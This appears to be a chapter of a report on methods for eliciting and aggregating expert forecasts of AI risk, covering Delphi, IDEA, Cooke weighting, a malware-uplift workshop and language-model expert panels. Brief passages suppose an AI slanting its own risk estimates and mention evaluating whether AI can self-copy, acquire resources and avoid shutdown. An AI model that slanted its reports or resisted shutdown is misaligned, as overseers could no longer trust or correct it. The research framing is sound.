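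That last point makes the question harder to interpret. If two experts disagree about what AI can do today, they may choose different scenarios even if they expect the same amount of progress. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but the author pointed out that longer surveys also lower the quality of answers. Bouchard is right that nobody can detect an anchoring effect from a single version of a question, but an organiser could test for one by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with little or no progress. This would also show whether people who chose "slow" expected robots that load dishwashers or no progress at all.

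The institute kept the scenarios, but the author agreed to add the words "best matching" to the report. By 2 December the institute had also corrected the wording that presented a share of panelists as a probability. Even a panelist who understood the item needed to know how the institute would score it. For example, titotal's expert, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer would then be 36% if the institute scores by squared error, but if it scores by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

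### Very small probabilities

A percentage scale also gives experts little help in distinguishing a small probability of an extreme event from a tiny one. An expert who believes the chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000 might write 1% because 0% seems wrong and few people think in hundredths of a percent. Her answer would then be 100 times higher than the probability she believes.

Bouchard describes a test of how much the format matters, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

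Rounding can't explain the difference, since someone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million would have rounded it to 0% or perhaps 1%. People may use "5%" loosely to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about", and may give a different number when they have to compare the event with others. But the examples could have pulled their answers too low, because people who read about lightning strikes may assume that the number after "1 in" should be very large. The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect, and nobody knows which median is nearer the truth.

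An organiser can reduce the risk of suggesting an answer by offering comparisons across the whole range. Coin tosses work well because their probabilities are exact and have nothing to do with disasters:

| Heads in a row | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 6.25% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.098% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.000095% |
| 24 | 1 in 16,777,216 | 0.000006% |

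The median of 5% lies between the chances of getting four and five heads in a row, and 1 in 15 million is close to the chance of 24. An expert could first choose the nearest row, then state her own odds, see them as a percentage, and change them if they look wrong. Comparisons with known risks, such as plane crashes, may be easier to imagine, but they need to cover the same period. A one-year risk is not comparable with the chance of extinction by 2100.

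The format probably matters less for experts who consider a catastrophe fairly likely. In AI Impacts' newest survey, according to Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 26% of researchers gave at least 25%. These answers are far above 1%, which is harder to interpret because it is the smallest nonzero whole number on a percentage scale.

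Paying experts for accuracy based on the Brier score gives them almost no incentive to work out whether they mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, although the difference could decide whether a government acts. An expert who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 but writes 1% worsens her expected score by only about 0.0001, the same as if she had written 51% for an event she considered a toss-up.

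### Rewriting a vague question

Take the question "Will AI be able to hack companies on its own by the end of 2027?" Whoever asks it first has to decide whether she wants to know about ability or actual use. Counting real attacks would require a source that records them and can tell whether a person helped. If she wants to know about ability, she could describe a test and ask for the probability of a result. The numbers below are illustrative, and should depend on the decision the answer is for:

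> In December 2027, a testing organisation that we have named in advance will test the newest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make available to it. It will use ten new, unpublished copies of company networks, each of which a professional security tester has taken full control of in 8 to 40 hours. What is the probability that at least one model takes full control of at least eight of the ten networks? Each model gets three attempts at each network, and at least two must succeed for the network to count. The testers may use any software around the model that existed before the test, including its developer's own memory features, but must use the same set-up for all ten networks. Each attempt may last up to 48 hours and cost up to $2,000 at list prices, and nobody helps the model after an attempt begins. An attempt fails if the model reads the scoring program's files or leaves the test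 network. The developers switch off safeguards that would make the models refuse the task. If the organisation doesn't complete the test on all three companies' models by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

The last condition prevents a missing test from counting as evidence that AI can't do the task. It applies whether or not a model has already succeeded, because voiding only unsuccessful tests would raise the share of "yes" answers among the questions that resolve. With the question defined this way, experts will all be estimating the same thing, and someone can score their estimates in January 2028.

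## Group procedures for estimating AI risk

Experts' estimates can differ by tens of percentage points even when they answer the same well-defined question. Whoever commissioned the estimates can average them, give some experts more weight than others, or let the experts talk to each other first. Procedures that combine these steps have modestly improved estimates in other fields. In AI risk, they have mostly shown what experts disagree about, because few of the estimates can be compared with an outcome.

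### From Delphi to IDEA

Most group procedures derive from Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert separately gives an estimate and written reasons. A facilitator removes the names, summarises the answers and the main arguments, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) states that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

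The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with a fixed number of rounds. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate:** Experts clarify what the questions mean, look for evidence, and privately give a first estimate, usually in the four-step format.
2. **Discuss:** They see each other's anonymous estimates and discuss why they differ, with a facilitator who asks people at both extremes to explain themselves.
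3. **Estimate:** They privately give a second, final estimate.
4. **Aggregate:** The organiser combines the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

The main difference between IDEA and Delphi is that IDEA does not require experts to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently. An expert who still believes 10% when everyone else says 40% can keep her estimate, and it counts in the average. In a procedure that continues until people converge, she may give way because she is tired of disagreeing, and readers of the final report would not know that she had disagreed.

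### What the protocol achieved on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of coral-eating starfish that divers would count on a particular reef. After 76 people gave their first estimates, the researchers randomly divided them into eight groups. Participants had two weeks for their first answers and ten days to exchange comments by email, and 58 completed both rounds. The researchers could not determine the correct answer to one question because the method of recording stranded turtles changed during the study.

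On the study's measure of error, where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 before the discussion and 0.035 after it. The median group average scored about 0.032 before and 0.027 after, so a group's average before the discussion was slightly more accurate than the typical individual after it. Roughly two thirds of the total improvement, from 0.042 to 0.027, came from averaging, which takes an organiser a few minutes. The rest came with the second round, which took weeks.

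The median hit rate of the groups' 80% ranges rose from 69% to 77%, or from nine of the 13 questions to ten. The typical width of the ranges did not change. Four groups gained a hit, one lost a hit, and three stayed the same.

Part of the benefit came from correcting mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute tow, noticed the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the actual count of 0.14. Two questions also turned out to be ambiguous, although the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them all. Most people changed little, revising a median of three best guesses and seven ranges out of 13. Individuals' changes to their best guesses usually helped (a median of 67% of the time), but changes to the groups' averages helped only 52% of the time.

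Hemming and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so they can't say how much of the second-round improvement came from the discussion rather than from thinking again. They also combined all 58 people into one large group, which did no better than the average group of five to nine. A few people are enough to cancel out errors in different directions, and adding more doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

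### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or will soon know them, but the experts don't. Testing makes sense because reputation is a poor guide to performance. On questions about the Great Barrier Reef, the most accurate and best calibrated participants weren't among those their peers had recommended.

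In a common version, experts give three values for each quantity: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the scale into four parts, and for a calibrated expert the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the shares the expert actually gets, and *N* for the number of test questions, the organiser calculates

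2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. (For large *N*, this follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is her calibration score. Two invented experts with ten test questions each might do as follows:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
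|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a calibrated expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 |

The organiser then weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The first expert's calibration score is about 100 times as high as the second's. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative, the first would get about 50 times the weight, so the group's estimate would be almost entirely hers.

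Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting experts by their performance improved group judgements, though any one study may not show that gain. In 2019, 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. According to Lorenz and Fritz, weighting made little difference to at least one central estimate, the one for 2050 under strong warming. Cooke's method is also hard to combine with the four-step format, because that format doesn't show how the remaining probability is split above and below the range.

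For AI risk, the harder problem is finding test questions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the catastrophes described in risk models haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources.

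An organiser could instead use questions about benchmark scores, but these test whether an expert can forecast capabilities, not whether she knows what criminals would do with them. Questions about past cyberattacks test her knowledge of attackers but not of AI. The domain experts' mixed results on AI and climate in the 2022 tournament suggest that skill in one area may not carry over to the other. The best test questions would probably be about unpublished results of uplift studies, which measure how much more often people succeed at a task when they have access to an AI system, but there are few such results.

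Test questions about AI may also be less independent than Cooke's formula assumes. If one new training method caused all four of the second expert's misses, the formula would count one mistake as four. Weighting experts equally is safer unless the organiser has many test questions from different periods and subjects.

### Five tasks and one step of a cyberattack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to turn benchmark results into a risk estimate. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large American company by sending its staff deceptive emails, installs malware, and steals data or money. They asked about only one step, the chance that the group develops and deploys the malware, given that the emails have worked and the group has access to a large language model.

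The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if this were the hardest task the model could solve. The organisers also told them the chance without a language model was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

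Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted. Two then couldn't attend, and two left after the first hour, so seven gave estimates for every task. The researchers excluded two people's answers after confirming in conversation that both had misread the question, which left five sets of estimates for the three hardest tasks.

Murray and colleagues estimate that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve all of the Cybench benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The models behind the lower estimate could reliably solve only tasks that took the fastest team up to about half an hour, but by the end of 2025 the best score on Cybench had reached 82%. The lower estimate is therefore out of date, and the higher one, which described a hypothetical model in early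 2025, is now much closer to describing real ones.

Several answers, such as 25.1% and 25.5%, are plainly small adjustments to the forecasters' 25%. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the experts thought a model would add than of the criminals' overall chance of success. The experts had no opportunity to correct the 25%, so if it was badly wrong, the estimates based on it are wrong too.

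### Two groups, two answers

The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. These are the averages of the final estimates for each group:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Task 2 | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Task 3 | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
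| Task 4 | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| Task 5 | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that competition tasks are neat and separate, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. Both arguments are plausible. The question had already specified what the model can do, so the groups disagreed about how much those capabilities would help criminals.

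The reported range of 40% to 65% hides this split. For the hardest task, the five experts' final best guesses were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, all outside that range. The average of 58% also depends on Group A having three members left and Group B two. Counting each group equally gives 55%, and if one of A's members had left instead of one of B's, the average would have been lower still. Someone planning defences would learn more from "either about 38% or about 72%, depending on how well competition tasks predict real attacks" than from an average.

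Five experts who have talked in two groups don't give five independent opinions. On the fourth task, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, which brought the group closer together and widened the gap to Group B from 18 points to 25. The member may have moved because the group's arguments were good, or because two colleagues had said 55% and 60%. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the organisers assigned people by employer, not at random. Reshuffling the groups between tasks would have shown whether the disagreement came from the people or from their discussions.

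Murray and colleagues suggest that Group B's cautious figures could serve as a lower bound on the uplift. These figures are lower than Group A's, but the true effect could be smaller still if malware development depends on skills that the tasks don't measure.

### What the order and the written reasons revealed

Some participants said afterwards that they had felt pulled towards a higher number each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Someone who had answered 28% and then 45% might feel that repeating 45% would look like an oversight. The two remaining members of Group B did raise their estimates with each task, but two of the three members of Group A lowered theirs between the second and third tasks.

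Those two decreases suggest a different problem. A model that can solve a harder task should still be able to solve the easier one, so the criminals' chance of success shouldn't fall. One expert explained that the third task seemed more tedious than creative, and that the model from the previous question might be more useful to an attacker. So at least one expert was judging how useful the task itself was, while the organisers wanted to know what solving it implied about the model. Other experts doubted whether the time a human team needs is a good measure of a task's difficulty for a model.

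The written reasons also show how some experts judged the tasks, which their numerical estimates alone would not have revealed. One expert called the fourth task very impressive but admitted to not understanding every stage of it. Two others suspected that they were overrating the fifth task, one of them because they had weak skills in the programming language involved. A task can look like evidence of great danger partly because the person judging it couldn't do it. In Group B, one expert wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from whether a task was hard to whether it resembled a real company's network.

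Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how skilled the criminals were with language models, and how much time the criminals had. The question also didn't specify whether the model had to solve the task once or consistently, or whether it had one attempt or several, and a capability question has to specify both. The discussion seems to have cleared up at least one misunderstanding, since an expert's estimate for the first task dropped from 75% to 30%. But it didn't help the two people whose answers the researchers later had to discard. Each discussion lasted five minutes, compared with ten days in the Great Barrier Reef study.

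### From one step to a whole risk model

The malware estimate covers one of six steps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) explain how to estimate a whole scenario. They multiply the number of groups that attempt the attack, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first set these values for attackers without AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and have at least one specialist review them. A panel of experts then estimates the values for attackers using increasingly capable AI models.

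Small changes in the factors of such a product compound quickly. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 24 groups, six attempts, 6% and $11 million, the expected damage rises to $95 million a year, although only one of the four factors rose by more than a fifth. Errors compound in the same way. If an expert puts the chance of success at each of six steps at 80%, the chance of completing all six is 26%, compared with 12% if the expert puts it at 70% per step.

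The new method fixes several weaknesses of the pilot:

- The "hardest task" is now one the model solves more than nine times out of ten, along with everything easier.
- The organisers explicitly ask experts to infer the model's broader abilities from the task.
- Experts give ranges in the four-step format instead of single numbers, and do some calibration exercises first.
- They work over a longer period, and superforecasters question their reasons in the discussion.

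All this takes up to a month of part-time work per scenario by people who know both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

The December paper also combines the experts' estimates differently. Hemming and colleagues averaged the lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. If one expert says 33% to 43% and another says 67% to 77%, this gives 50% to 60%, which lies outside both ranges. Murray and colleagues instead run a simulation that picks one expert at random on each run and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. The result keeps both clusters of estimates, so readers can see that the experts disagree. It also keeps each expert's estimates together, which matters if someone who expects many attackers also expects them to succeed often.

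To check their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with explanations, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three. This test takes little effort and more organisers should copy it, but it shows only that one reviewer noticed planted errors. It provides little evidence about errors that he and the organisers might share.

Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, are more critical of the whole approach. They say the growing reliance on experts partly makes up for weak evaluations, because no test measures what a criminal group could do with a model and so somebody has to guess. Better tests are often the better remedy, as the split between Groups A and B also suggests. They add that risk models rarely cover more than a few scenarios, so their totals are closer to lower bounds than to estimates of the whole risk.

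Jackson and colleagues also question the common assumption that the quantities in a model are independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. But ten quantities have 45 pairs, and asking about every pair would exhaust the experts. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several simple models and comparing the results. Two models' damage estimates may differ by a factor of ten even though the same defence reduces the damage most in both, which is enough for many decisions.

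### Language models in place of experts

Because suitable experts are scarce, several teams have asked language models to play them. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and took it through Delphi-style rounds of estimates, summaries and revisions. They used several models, mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results, in a single round. Across three benchmarks, the two main models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five or six percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' results was off by 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the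 names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were relying on prior information about particular AI systems.

The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated, because they hadn't asked for a particular level of confidence. Agreement within a panel isn't a good sign of certainty either, because five roles played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five. In another of their tests, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points before the exchange of views and 0.5 points after it. The same role played by different models still differed by 4.4 points.

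They then repeated the malware study. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's result looks like a success next to Group A's, but it would have looked like a failure if Group B had been the only human group. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher. In the December paper, the language model gave much lower estimates than the human experts for systems that solve all of Cybench. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and when people disagree with each other, a model's agreement with some of them can't show whose estimates are right.

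One clear advantage of language models is that an organiser can ask them again. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, panels of simulated experts gave much lower ransom amounts than human experts. The background material listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, instead of the average among those who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Testing a draft question on a language model is a cheap way to find ambiguities before experts see it, even for an organiser who doesn't trust the model's numbers.

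Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models to estimate AI risk means asking them to assess the danger of systems like themselves, a problem that accuracy on benchmarks can't remove. If language models tend to underrate what language models can do, a panel of them will share the error, and a more capable system might even have an incentive to slant its answers. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates even if they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues favour combining the estimates with human oversight.

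### Risk if a capability arrives

An expert who gives a low probability of an AI-assisted attack may think that the relevant AI capability is far off, or that it wouldn't help attackers much. The Forecasting Research Institute separated these two beliefs in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then the same risk if AI systems reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

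The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most experts expected AI to match them only after 2030, but tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts had underestimated AI by at least five years, and many benchmark forecasts have also underestimated it.

The institute's 0.3% risk estimate rested on a mistaken belief about when AI would reach the capability. Only the conditional question lets a reader correct that date and see that the experts' other beliefs imply a risk of 1.5%, five times as high. But an expert who imagined the capability arriving in 2032 may also have imagined better AI agents and cheaper laboratory equipment by then, so her 1.5% may be too high for 2025. Experts who learn that a system has passed the test may also decide that the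 test was less demanding than they thought. An organiser should show them the result and ask again.

The experts also estimated the risk with controls on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Their median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, close to the original figure. Nobody can yet check this estimate, but governments can use it to see what the experts think is worth doing.

### When exchanging reasons leaves the gap open

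The discussion in IDEA lasts from minutes to days, but people who disagree about AI risk may need longer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 22 people spent weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

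At the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance and the median sceptic 0.12%. Neither side had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

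The disagreement was partly about speed. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The disagreement wasn't mainly about events in the next few years, and it didn't arise because one side hadn't heard the other's arguments.

With estimates this far apart, the last step of IDEA, aggregation, determines the result. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.7%. Both methods are standard, but neither number describes what anyone in the study believed. It is more honest to report the two views separately, with the reasons for each.

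### Which estimates an outcome can correct

Only some of these results have faced a test, and others may never do so:

| Study | Checked or checkable soon | Not checkable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Great Barrier Reef | 13 of the 14 quantities | |
| Malware workshop | The effect of AI on people attempting a similar task | Criminals' true chance of success |
| Scalable Delphi | Benchmark success rates | Estimates of risk |
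| Biorisk study | When AI matches the virologists | A yearly risk of 0.3% or 1.5% |
| Adversarial collaboration | The questions that resolve by 2030 | The chance of catastrophe by 2100 |

The biorisk figures show why waiting does little to test estimates of rare events. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

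Outcomes may help test estimates sooner for more frequent harms. One of the December paper's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems solve nearly all of another cybersecurity benchmark, and Murray and colleagues think security companies would notice the rise. If no such rise appears, something in the model is wrong, but a rise might have causes other than AI, because AI, attackers and defences are all changing at the same time.

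Murray and colleagues therefore also plan to publish predictions in advance for uplift studies, which Jackson and colleagues recommend for testing one part of a risk model at a time. Such a study could resolve much of the dispute between Groups A and B. Researchers would recruit people with the skills of a typical criminal group, give a random half of them an AI system that can solve the hardest task, and have everyone attack a closed test network. If about 25% succeed without the AI system, Group A expects about 72% to succeed with it and Group B expects 38%. Forty people in the half with AI would be enough to tell these predictions apart, although volunteers may differ from criminals in persistence and experience.

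## Whether effects found in lay people hold for experts

In the experiments that asked people to explain zippers, trade policies and helicopters, most participants were students or online workers. AI experts know far more about their subject than those participants knew about theirs, so they may overrate their understanding less, or react differently when they find a gap in it. Studies of cyclists, IT professionals and epidemiologists suggest that expertise makes best guesses more accurate but often leaves people overconfident. None of these studies tested whether explaining a mechanism improves an expert's estimates. The weakest step in the argument that explaining would help AI experts is from how well they think they understand something to how confident they are in a forecast.

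### Graduates and their own fields

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil examined whether people can judge how well they would explain topics in a field they know. People with more expertise were more confident that they could explain things. But when they gave full explanations, they were surprised by the limits of their understanding.

In Fisher and Keil's first experiment, education helped people judge their ability accurately on topics they were merely familiar with. In the second, educated people overrated themselves on topics related to their college major. Fisher and Keil traced this in a third experiment to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. A chemistry graduate, for example, might rate herself by what she could write in her final exams, and notice how much she has forgotten only when she has to write it again.

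These "experts" were mostly graduates, not people who work on the topic every day. If forgetting is the cause, the illusion should be larger in a policy adviser who wrote a thesis on neural networks in 2015 than in a researcher who trains language models every week. The adviser's knowledge may also be out of date even if she remembers her thesis perfectly, because AI methods have changed since then.

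### Cyclists and bicycles

Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested people's knowledge of bicycles by giving them a sketch of one with parts missing. They drew in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain, then tried to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. Many non-experts drew the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Everyone also rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7, before and after the tasks.

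| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The expert group included more men, and men made fewer errors than women in every group, but experts also did better than non-experts of the same sex. The experts' ratings rose after the tasks, while the small drops among non-experts were not statistically significant. So a test of understanding can make experts more confident, and in this case their performance justified it.

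The cyclists' and graduates' tasks were very different, so their results may not conflict. Cyclists see the chain and pedals every week, and placing three parts is easier than giving a full explanation. Another 58 non-experts, who could look at a real bicycle while they drew, made no more errors than the cycling experts. AI experts can't look at what produces a capability in the same way, although they can try the system and read transcripts of its work.

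### Narrower ranges around better guesses

Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily make people's ranges better calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 IT professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design keeps group differences in age or education from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

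| Type of question | Hit rate in one's own field | Hit rate in the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities, such as the number of students | 43% | 36% |

On the percentage questions, experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. On the quantities, experts had a modest advantage. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the IT quantities ran into the billions and students didn't make their ranges wide enough for numbers that large.

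People who use experts' ranges expect them to contain the right answer much more often than they do. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the hit rates on the percentage questions. The students predicted 75% for experts, which was 31 points too high, and 48% for novices, which was nearly right.

Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review gave mixed results. When professionals in advertising, oil and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges, the ranges contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Currency experts made more accurate best guesses than well-informed novices, but their 90% ranges contained the exchange rate no more often. Auditors did much better. Their 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, and they were underconfident with 50% and 80% ranges. But the researchers had trained the auditors in giving probabilities and let them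 revise their answers, so their skill may have come from the training rather than from auditing.

Experts and novices may also respond differently to the same question format. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues note that asking for a best guess before a range narrowed people's ranges in one study and widened them in another, and that some researchers attribute the difference to expertise. Mandel and colleagues found that the order had no detectable effect on the width of the ranges, but they tested only members of the public. An organiser who cares about the order should therefore test it on experts.

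### Experts at the start of the pandemic

Expertise helped more in a study of forecasts about COVID-19. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people for four estimates for the end of that year, along with ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists.

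| Estimate for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Lay people's median | Experts' hit rate | Lay people's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected people worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected people in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

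A calibrated person would expect three of the four outcomes to fall inside her ranges. The median expert captured two and the median lay person captured none. Lay people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test also had a median of zero, so numeracy doesn't explain the experts' advantage.

Still, the experts were clearly overconfident, and part of their error was that they centred their ranges in the wrong place. A range centred on the median guess of 30,000 deaths, extending by the same factor in each direction, would have had to run from about 12,000 to 75,000 just to reach the outcome. The four outcomes were also not independent tests, because Recchia and colleagues calculated infections from deaths and the fatality rate. The experts were volunteers from social media, and only 93 of them gave usable answers to every question.

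One likely reason expertise improved hit rates here but not for the currency experts is that lay people had no idea roughly how many infections to expect. Someone who expects 250,000 infections would need an enormous range to include 6.4 million. Anyone forecasting an exchange rate a week ahead can start from today's rate, which leaves less for expertise to add. AI surveys often supply the current value too, so expertise may improve hit rates less on benchmark questions than on questions without such a starting point.

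### Practice, feedback and proof of calibration

Some experts learn to be well calibrated. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites Murphy and Winkler's 1977 work on weather forecasters for the claim that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day finds out by the next day whether it rained, and so gets feedback on nearly the same question 365 times a year. Experience without such feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

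AI experts get less useful feedback, and on many risk estimates they get none. Some benchmark results arrive within months, but the questions and the systems change, and most opinions are never written down as probabilities. People who use an AI tool don't find out how long the work would have taken without it, which may be why the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

It is also hard to show that an individual expert is calibrated. An ordinary statistical test assumes she is calibrated and looks for evidence against this, so even a badly calibrated expert may pass if there are few questions. Dharmarathne and colleagues propose a test that instead assumes the expert is miscalibrated. To pass on 90% ranges, she must give convincing evidence that her true hit rate is between 85% and 95%.

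Few experts could pass the test with the usual 10 to 30 questions. In a Japanese programme for burying radioactive waste, the best of 21 experts gave 16 ranges, of which 14 contained the true value. This result was borderline, so it was decided by a random draw, and the expert failed. The test is more useful than simply comparing hit rates with stated confidence only when an expert gives at least about 80 to 100 ranges. Someone who answers four AI questions a month that resolve quickly would need about two years to answer that many.

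### Are scientists' explanations illusions?

In a 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that scientists, too, usually believe they understand more than they do. Models that predict well can add to the illusion, because people take accurate prediction as a sign that they know the causes. Their examples include Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. His explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers for slightly different problems.

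The essay's examples show that capable scientists can misunderstand simple methods such as linear regression, but they are weaker evidence than experiments on how scientists rate their own understanding. Several replies question whether "illusion" is the right word. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) points out that every explanation is incomplete, and would reserve the term for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how little it covers. *What Understanding Is For* (Motz, Magliano and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an understanding is adequate for its purpose, rather than whether it is complete. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello, 2026) adds that the essay's own vague terms may encourage the illusions it describes.

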